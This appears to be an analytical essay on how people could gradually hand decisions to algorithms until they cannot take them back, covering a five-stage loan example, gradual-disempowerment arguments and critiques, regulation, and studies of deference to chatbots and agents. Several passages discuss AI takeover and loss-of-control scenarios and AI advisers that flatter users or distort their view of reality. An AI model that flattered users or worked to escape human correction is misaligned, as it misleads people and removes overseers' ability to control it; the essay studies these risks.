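Another proposal would give the task to a machine. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that humanity might build an "AI Nanny" with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. It would protect people from dangers such as nanotechnology and hold back more advanced AI until researchers had solved the safety problems. The idea is attractive because the Nanny's intelligence would be limited and its main purpose would be to gain time rather than to rule permanently.

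However, the limits would apply mostly to the Nanny's purpose, not its power. To hold back advanced AI everywhere, it would have to watch every large computing centre and overrule any government that protected one. That would make it a singleton or very close to one, even if it never interfered with anything else. Its designers would also have to solve part of the safety problem in advance, since the Nanny itself would have to be safe. And it would have to give up its power when its work was done, although it might be the only agency able to decide when that was.

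## The argument that people will hand over their decisions step by step

A singleton is dangerous because one agency has too much power. People might also lose control by handing their decisions, a few at a time, to algorithms that nobody meant to put in charge. This process would end in the supersession of human choice, in which algorithms decide and people can no longer in practice overrule them or take the decisions back.

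### Five stages, from advice to supersession

A bank's decisions about loans could pass through five stages on the way there.

| Stage | How the bank lends |
|---|---|
| 1. The algorithm advises | A program estimates that an applicant has a 4 percent chance of not repaying. A loan officer reads the estimate, talks to the applicant and decides. |
| 2. It sets the default | The program marks each application "approve" or "refuse". The officer can change the mark but must write a justification, so most marks stand. |
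| 3. It decides, and a person can overrule it | The program sends out the answers itself. Refused applicants can appeal to an officer who has the file, the time and the authority to reverse the decision. |
| 4. It decides, and people can overrule it only on paper | The officer keeps the authority but gets 960 appeals in an eight-hour day, or 30 seconds for each. The program gives no reasons, and the officer takes the blame for any reversed decision that goes wrong. |
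| 5. No person could take the decision back | Nobody at any bank can judge a loan any more. Investors and regulators rely on the same programs, and lending would collapse without them. |

At the third stage, the bank has only delegated its decisions, because its staff can still overrule the program. At the fourth, people have lost control of individual loans, but the directors could still hire more officers or scrap the program. Supersession is complete only at the fifth stage. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

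Someone willing to accept any loss could take back almost any decision, so "could" needs a limit. A reasonable one is that people have lost a decision if they could not survive the losses from taking it back. Whether a decision is lost then depends on who is trying to take it back. A single bank that went back to using loan officers might go bankrupt, but a parliament could make every bank do so over ten years. As long as the parliament can do this, lending has not reached the fifth stage.

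The scale applies separately to each kind of decision, and a decision can move down it as well as up. A country could have judges who use algorithms only for advice and advertisers who have let algorithms choose their advertisements for years.

### Kaczynski, Joy and Harari

A well-known early version of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The Washington Post (1995) printed his manifesto, which includes a few paragraphs on intelligent machines. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for people to make, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or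 machines to seize it.

Kaczynski also described a second possibility, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the large machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. People still disagree about which of the two is more likely.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) made Kaczynski's passage widely known. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had come across it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in his reasoning. He raised the subject with the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said that if people merged with robots, one of the scenarios in question, the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was at peace with this, but if Kaczynski was right, people would lose control by getting used to each change.

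The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued more broadly in *Homo Deus* (2016) that people once looked to gods for authority and later to their own feelings and choices, and that authority will next move to algorithms that know people better than they know themselves. In his account, an algorithm may start as an oracle, become an agent and end as a sovereign. A navigation app, for example, is an oracle when it recommends a route and an agent when it drives the car. These three roles correspond roughly to the first, third and fifth stages of the scale.

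### Gradual disempowerment and the erosion of control

The most detailed version of the argument is by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
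3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they fail together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

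None of these claims depends on a machine seeking power. The second matters most because it means people have a kind of influence they rarely notice and have never had to defend.

In the economy, this influence comes from wages. About 60 percent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Companies try to please consumers because consumers have money, which most of them get by doing useful work. If AI did the work instead, companies might earn more by supplying one another's machines than by selling to consumers. People could be richer than today and still control a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

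Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined all its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. This limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated. Human culture might still flourish in some ways. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the Indigenous cultures of North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but little influence on the states around them.

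Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even autocrats have had a reason to educate their people and avoid provoking them too far. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would be in a similar position. It would also escape one of the oldest checks on rulers, which is that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

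*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process, which it calls the erosion of control. Companies first use AI for emails and administrative tasks, and later to run departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as impractical as switching off the power grid. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would be outmatched. Control passes to machines through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", much as Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers rent one mental ability after another.

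*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports Bales's distinction between three ways AI could disempower people. It could dominate them by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. The step-by-step argument is mostly about incapacitation and disenfranchisement, so evidence that AI systems don't try to dominate anyone would not refute it.

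Together, these accounts rest on five premises:

1. Algorithms come to make most important decisions better or more cheaply than people.
2. Those who keep people in the loop lose to competitors who don't.
3. People's skills and understanding fade when they stop deciding.
4. Institutions that no longer need people stop serving them.
5. By the time people want their decisions back, they can't get them.

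### Whether people would pay for human decisions

An algorithm can replace a person without making better decisions. A program that judges loans slightly worse than a loan officer will still be more profitable if it costs a hundredth as much and the extra losses are small.

But people care about more than cost and accuracy. A defendant may want a jury, and a patient may want a doctor who has met them. Someone who missed payments during a divorce may want to explain this to a person. If enough customers pay for human decisions, companies will keep offering them, just as shops still sell handmade furniture.

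Lending shows a weakness in this objection. The people who most want a human loan officer will often be those the programs have refused. Suppose 2 percent of the borrowers the programs approve fail to repay, and 12 percent of those they refuse would fail to repay if given a loan. A bank that advertises human officers will attract many of the riskier group. If its officers can't pick out the good borrowers among them, the bank has to raise its interest rates to cover the losses and the officers' salaries. Its safer customers then leave for a cheaper bank, and the losses per customer rise further.

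People can more easily keep a human making the decisions when the person who pays also bears the consequences, as with a private tutor or a therapist. This probably won't keep humans making decisions in lending, insurance or hiring, where the decisions are about someone other than the person paying for them.

People may also have less money to pay for human decisions if wages fall, and their tastes could change. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response from 2025, suggests that wealthy human consumers would keep culture serving their interests. People would see that those harmed by AI content were doing badly, and would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit answered in the comments that culture largely creates consumers' preferences. A generation brought up by AI tutors might see no point in paying for a human decision.

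Humans will probably keep making the decisions in some parts of life for a long time because people want them to. That demand does much less to keep humans in charge of investment, administration and war, where the people affected are usually not the customers.

### Competition and the rules that could restrain it

Competition pushes people out of small decisions more strongly than large ones. If a loan officer's review costs 300 dollars, it adds 3 percentage points to the cost of a one-year loan of 10,000 dollars. On a loan of 300,000 dollars it adds only 0.1 points, which many borrowers would hardly notice. Competition on cost should therefore remove people first from small, frequent decisions. A company choosing where to build a factory can easily let its directors think for a month. They would come under pressure to hand over the choice only if an algorithm chose much better sites or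 if a month's delay was expensive.

Regulation could remove much of this pressure. If the law required an officer's review for every loan, all banks would pay for it and none would lose customers to a cheaper rival. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. However, they expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them. Countries that accept the cost may also fall behind those that refuse, leaving people with the least influence in the most powerful economies.

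*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so if one cheats, the others can punish it by refusing to cooperate. Truthful AI could also warn their leaders where the competition was heading.

The same critic also tried to make the strongest case for the other side and found it more convincing than expected. In that version, about 20 leading developers are spread across several rival blocs. Before one country could trust another's AI to keep an agreement, its own AI would have to inspect that AI's code and training data. The other country would refuse because the inspecting AI might pass on secrets, so neither AI could verify the other.

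In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable test.

Human oversight may be even harder to inspect than AI. An inspector can count a bank's loan officers and read their signatures, but can't tell from a signature whether the officer thought about the application or just approves everything in 30 seconds. So a bank could report that it is at the third stage when it is really at the fourth. Regulators could send in test applications with obvious errors to see whether the officers catch them. This would work much better within a country than between rival armies, which would be very unlikely to let each other run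 such tests.

Regulation is thus a good answer to competition between companies under one government. It is a weaker answer to competition between governments.

### Fading skills and AI advisers

People can lose a skill even before a machine takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and students have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. If loan officers work for 40 years, their ages are spread evenly and banks stop hiring, half will be gone after 20 years and all after 40. New officers need experienced ones to teach them, so to preserve the skill, banks would have to start training again well before the last officer retired.

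*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions which treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck have good reason to remove it. Eventually people lack the expertise to contest a decision, and they also lack the social standing to do so because nobody expects them to understand it.

AI advisers could also strengthen human choice. A good one might explain a loan decision in plain language, point out what the loan officer had overlooked and show how the result would change if the applicant's income rose. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes deferring to AI from being disempowered by it. Deference does harm if it distorts someone's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own. A person who follows a reliable adviser towards goals they have chosen may have more control over their life than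 before.

People can also supervise work they couldn't do themselves. A passenger who can't fly a plane still knows whether it has landed in the right city. A bank's directors can check after five years how many borrowers have repaid, even if they couldn't have chosen the borrowers.

But results don't reveal every kind of mistake. If a program refuses loans to 1,000 people and 900 of them would have repaid, the bank's records will show no error, because it never lent them any money. The directors could find out by lending to a small random sample of the people refused, but somebody must understand the problem well enough to think of this and accept the extra losses. Fewer people will have that understanding if nobody makes lending decisions themselves.

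The larger difficulty is whom the adviser would serve. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit replied to researchers who expect future AI to solve the problem. He doubted that a typical person would have a superhuman adviser that represented them faithfully. He thought a powerful company or government would probably have built the adviser, after weaker AI systems had already changed that organisation's goals over several years.

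*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers a commercial version of this worry, in which people prefer AI advisers that flatter them, and companies stop selling the ones that don't. It argues that the market probably wouldn't go that far, because AI has to be truthful where users can check its answers, and this may make it more truthful elsewhere. A company's own staff also have strong reasons to want honest answers.

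AI advisers make people less likely to lose all understanding of the decisions made for them. They do less to preserve people's ability to do the work without AI, which people would need if they stopped trusting their advisers.

### What owners and voters would still control

Even if institutions no longer needed human work, people would still have their property and votes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest the money for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax them heavily. Competition doesn't require anyone to let AI own property, since a person can give an AI complete freedom to make money and still own the proceeds.

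Replacing lost wages need not be very expensive. For example, a country of 100 people might have a yearly income of 10 million dollars, with 6 million paid in equal wages of 60,000 dollars each and the other 4 million going to ten owners. If AI then did all the work and doubled the total to 20 million, the owners would get everything. A 30 percent tax on that income would raise 6 million dollars, enough to pay everyone their old 60,000.

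The money is the same, but the 90 people without capital are in a much weaker position because they can no longer threaten to strike and the government no longer needs their taxes. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state instead of removing it. The payments will continue only if the 90 can still make the government listen to them.

In the comments on the critical response, Kulveit doubted that legal power would remain real power. He pointed out that Britain has collected customs in the monarch's name since roughly the 13th century. Early kings had much say over the charges and could spend the money, but today's king has practically no such power. Kulveit expects officials and executives to lose power in the same way, because a large institution's AI would serve the institution, and the people nominally in charge would only approve what the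 AI did.

Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others. If AI followed a similar course, it would take over some countries violently and the rest would surrender, which is not gradual disempowerment. According to a further comment, some aristocrats gave up power because writers such as Voltaire had sincerely convinced them. This is closer to Kulveit's account, though the commenter hoped that open debate would persuade people to give up power only when that was right.

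Kulveit and colleagues also cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects to stay powerful by owning the right shares. But the aristocrats lost to other people, so their decline doesn't show that wealth can leave human control altogether.

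Much of this dispute is about what it means for an AI to be aligned, that is, to do what people want. Kulveit thinks that people could lose power even if AI did what its developers wanted and handled conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. He argues that if a government's AI obeyed the president, the country would become a personal dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. If it obeyed the state as a whole, no human would have much real power over it. The critic replied that leaders would see this coming and change the AI's goals, and that an AI faithful to the state should pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

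The critic's reply is persuasive about the leaders but gives everyone else much less reassurance. The critic accepts that ordinary people could lose most of their influence, and guesses that extreme concentration of power is about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI. Such a concentration of power would be Kaczynski's second possibility. It would not replace human choice in the sense used here, because a few people could still overrule the algorithms, though a refused borrower whose vote had no effect might not notice the difference.

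### Whether people could take their decisions back

Gradual change leaves time to react. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem much better once it begins, will have powerful AI to help them, and will have an enormous incentive to act if everyone is losing control. This is a reason to work first on dangers that could arrive suddenly.

The early signs could be misleading, however. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. People who judged by their pay would think things were going well until shortly before the collapse. Kulveit adds that specialists tend to expect a solution from outside their own field. Those who see that workers will lose economic power rely on the state to redistribute income. Those who see that the state may stop responding to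 citizens rely on democratic culture, and those who worry about culture hope for an economic or political solution. Each hope is reasonable by itself, but the economy, the state and culture are all becoming less dependent on people at the same time.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios portray people as far too passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens the process and almost none that holds it back. Yet new technology has often met organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812; farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s; and American screenwriters have used their union to demand rules on AI. People who feel they are losing a freedom often try to get it back. Jedlička also expects large differences between countries, because the European Union, China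 and the United States have very different institutions. Fear of advanced AI could even change its course before it arrives, a possibility he calls a social singularity.

This is a good criticism of any forecast of a smooth, uniform decline. It is less effective against the premise that people can't take their decisions back, because resistance would have to succeed as well as occur. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that some groups will depend on AI for their living and defend it, and that people could still lose control permanently. Events might also follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. But if people commanded that state, a failed revolt would leave power with those people rather than the algorithms.

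A better objection is that people could take decisions back as slowly as they gave them away. Kaczynski's remark about suicide applies to switching off all the machines at once. No country could do without electricity for a year, but many have replaced their coal-fired power stations one at a time. In the same way, a government could require banks to train new loan officers and return a tenth of all lending decisions to them each year. Lending would continue, and the government could stop the transfer if the results were bad.

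People could take back lending decisions even after losing much of their skill, as long as some of them remembered how to lend or AI could teach them. But for ten years the country would pay more for worse or slower decisions, while its rivals would not. It could probably bear this in lending, but it might not in its army, since a rival could attack before the ten years were over.

### The premise that carries the most weight

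The premise about competition matters most, because the changes described by the other premises would be much less dangerous without it. Algorithms might still decide better and people might still forget how to decide, but a society with no rivals to fear could keep training some experts, tolerate some inefficiency, reverse its mistakes slowly and keep paying people whose work it didn't need. Strong competition would rule out each of these precautions, because taking them would put a society at a disadvantage.

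Kaczynski's passage does not mention competition, and a society could certainly become dependent gradually through convenience alone. A government with no rivals might take no precautions just because nothing had gone wrong yet. But neglect is easier to correct than pressure from a rival, because one alarming failure might be enough to change people's minds. Competitors could all see the danger and still have no safe way to stop unless the others stopped too.

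Opinions about the likely outcome differ enormously. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that humanity faces an additional 50 percent chance of gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats the process mainly as a useful way to think about other risks. Both are personal judgements, but the disagreement is largely about whether a few governments and companies could agree to compete less fiercely. They could still use AI, but competition would have to be weak enough for each of them to keep people who could manage without it.

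## How far people already defer to algorithms

Most of the evidence comes from the early stages of the scale, where an algorithm gives advice or sets a default and a person still decides. Researchers can count how often people follow an algorithm and how often they notice its mistakes. They have a much harder time finding out whether people could manage without it, which is the difference between delegation and the replacement of human choice.

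### Trust in algorithms before chatbots

Psychologists used to worry that people trusted algorithms too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. They forecast how well business students had done on their course, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

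The model was more accurate than people in every study, and in the airline task people's errors were almost twice as large. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, because they had seen it make mistakes. This happened even though 83 percent of those who saw both the model's and the person's forecasts had seen the model do better. Seeing a person make larger mistakes did not reliably make participants less likely to choose the person.

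In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. People may therefore be comfortable letting an algorithm make nearly the whole decision as long as they can intervene a little.

In other experiments, people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some believed the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45 percent of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30 percent of the way towards the people's. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have gone up to 152 for the algorithm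 and 149 for the people. When Logg and colleagues described one of their experiments to other researchers, the researchers predicted that participants would rely more on advice from people.

The preference for the algorithm's advice weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

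The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the algorithm at work chose it more often than they chose a person. People seem to trust an algorithm until they see it fail. Losing trust after a failure would be a useful safeguard if failures were easy to see, but chatbot users often never learn the right answer.

### Wrong answers from chatbots

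In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. In the first of three experiments, 359 people attempted seven such puzzles. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some of the questions incorrectly.

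People without the chatbot got 46 percent of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71 percent right when it was accurate and 32 percent when it was not. They were more confident than those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Participants consulted the chatbot on 53 percent of the questions where it was wrong, and when they did, they followed its answer 80 percent of the time. It therefore misled them on about 42 percent of those questions (0.53 × 0.80). The 80 percent figure is a better measure of how well they checked its answers.

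In the third experiment, with 450 people, participants checked the advice better when they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They overruled 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad and not just more suspicious. They still accepted most of the wrong advice.

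An adviser can also change whether people answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because their chatbot almost always got these wrong. In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could ask the chatbot declined 6 percent.

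In a later experiment, people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those with a chatbot asked it for help slightly less often than people with no money at stake, and their accuracy rose from 10 to 17 percent. Those without it got 33 percent right. Average confidence was 74 out of 100 with the chatbot and 38 without it.

It made little difference whether people asked for the advice. When it appeared on the screen unrequested and no money was at stake, they declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, against 35 percent without it. This is relevant to search engines and office software, which increasingly show AI suggestions to people who have not requested any. But AI advice can also help people make decisions. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 British and American adults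 four scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases, such as throwing good money after bad. Some had to click for AI advice, others saw it by default, and a third group saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The AI could reduce people's biases, but how much depended on its design and on the bias.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how people respond to repeated advice from the same assistant. Participants discussed five questions on science, logic and probability with a chatbot and could then change their answers. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the accurate chatbot 67 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 percent. Without this feedback,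 the inaccurate chatbot persuaded people 48 percent of the time and the accurate one 38 percent, and participants showed no sign of having learned which kind they were dealing with.

These questions were very hard. In a preliminary test, 90 students chose between two answers to each and got 47 percent right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Participants therefore had little knowledge with which to judge the chatbot. Many real decisions are like this; a patient, for example, usually can't check a diagnosis.

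All these experiments show what happens when AI is wrong, but not how often it is wrong, because the researchers chose the questions or told the chatbot what to argue. Marcoccia and colleagues tried some newer models on their film questions and found them often right on all but the hardest. Following an adviser that is right 99 percent of the time may be sensible, even if it means missing its errors the other 1 percent of the time. The participants were also still at the first stage of the scale. They could ignore the chatbot without penalty, but their own trust kept them from overruling it.

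### Advice on real problems

People also report following AI advice about health, work and relationships. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most discussed a problem of their own with the chatbot GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 76 percent of these participants reported that they had followed its advice. The share was above 60 percent even for high-stakes advice, which the researchers judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was.

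In the comparison group, which talked to a chatbot about hobbies, 60 percent also reported following its advice. Some of the 76 percent may therefore reflect a general willingness to try a chatbot's suggestions, or to report having tried them. Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with the chat about hobbies. Participants had weeks to think the advice over and were free to ask a friend or do nothing.

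People also pay some attention to an adviser's reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that AI changed people's minds about everyday moral dilemmas as much as human advisers did, although participants rated the humans as more trustworthy. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI that discusses this work, people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly. A weak moral argument is probably easier to spot than a wrong fact about a film, because people can judge the argument without looking anything up.

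### Whether skills fade

If people lose the ability to decide for themselves, they may be unable to take decisions back from an algorithm even when the law allows it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved people's results while they had it. Once they had to work alone, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had help.

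How people use AI help seems to matter more than how often they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. But their progress was more closely linked to how much reasoning they still did themselves than to how often they asked. Someone who tries a puzzle before asking for a hint may therefore lose little by asking.

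In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can become cancerous in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. If the patients were comparable, the doctors were missing growths they would previously have found in about six of every hundred patients.

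*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews this research, warns that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. It also says the experiments don't establish lasting loss of skill, and it cites one that found immediate benefits from AI with no later decline. Tests given a few minutes after the help stops can't show whether a week's practice would restore the skill. The evidence supports the premise that people get worse at what they stop doing, but it doesn't yet show that they would struggle to regain the skill.

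### Conversations with AI assistants

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million real conversations, rather than experiments, with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used AI models to classify the conversations and find cases in which Claude might give someone a distorted picture of reality, make value judgements for them, or take over actions that should express their own values.

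Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those on software development, the most common use.

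In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages, often over more than 50 exchanges, and appeared to send them word for word. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some people later regretted sending messages it had drafted, and one of their complaints was that the words were not their own. The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in about 1 conversation in 5,600. This is probably an undercount, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

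Users rated the riskier conversations more favorably than average. Such ratings can influence how developers train their models, so this lends some support to the worry that companies will sell advisers that flatter their customers. Among the conversations users rated, the share that were risky also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people giving ratings may have changed.

Someone who sends a message Claude wrote is only at the second stage of the scale, since they could write the next one themselves. A few users seemed less free. More than 1 conversation in 10,000 showed signs of severe dependence, such as users saying they could not get through the day without the assistant. These conversations are the closest the data come to showing people who can't take their decisions back, but the evidence is only what each person wrote in a single conversation.

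### Agents and work

Users of an AI agent have to decide how closely to watch it, because it carries out tasks as well as giving advice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action. New users let it work without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people who had used it 750 times.

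The experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, roughly from the second stage of the scale to the third. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that they were still paying attention, which is plausible. But when nobody checks an agent's steps in advance, more of its mistakes need an interruption, so the higher rate doesn't prove that users caught a larger share of them.

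Across almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 percent on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex, where mistakes would be hardest to find. These figures cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and about half of the actions were in software engineering. Claude classified the actions, and it could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.

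Even when a person has to approve an action, approval can become a habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of its permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because the 7 percent they refuse could include all of the requests that deserved refusal or none of them.

Google DeepMind found that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But "steer" could mean anything from designing a change in detail to typing one line of instructions, so the figure shows that people took part in most changes, but not how much they decided.

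DeepMind's programmers use AI far more than most workers do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily. Nearly half rarely or never used it, so a typical workplace could still do without it.

### Benefits and bail

Governments have let much simpler algorithms make decisions that matter greatly to the people affected. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme searched for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and often spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months and then claimed benefits for six months with no income, the scheme would treat them as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when they had earned nothing,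 and so calculate a debt they did not owe.

Officials had previously checked such mismatches by hand. The scheme removed most of this work and left people to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people.

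Robodebt was formally at the third stage, since anyone could challenge a debt. For people who had lost their payslips, it was at the fourth, where the right to overrule an algorithm exists but is of little use. The country as a whole never came close to the fifth. After a legal challenge, the government admitted that the method was unlawful, stopped using it and refunded the money. The algorithm did little more than divide annual income by 26, so the case also shows that an algorithm doesn't need to be intelligent to take a decision out of people's hands.

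A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a computed risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million criminal cases and found that the law changed how judges set bail at first, but that they gradually returned to their old habits.

So a decision can move back up the scale without anyone ordering it. Kentucky's judges had a freedom that a bank lacks, because no rival court could take their cases by following the algorithm more closely. This fits the view that competition is the most important premise, though one state is weak evidence for it.

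### Laws that reserve decisions for people

The European Union's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people some protection against both kinds of outcome. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. When the exception rests on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A bank relying on one of these exceptions may therefore operate at the third stage but not the fourth.

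Because of the word "solely", a company could avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. It held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan, even if a person at the bank formally makes that decision.

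The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many that judge creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

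These obligations were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. Most evidence about how well the rules work is therefore some years away.

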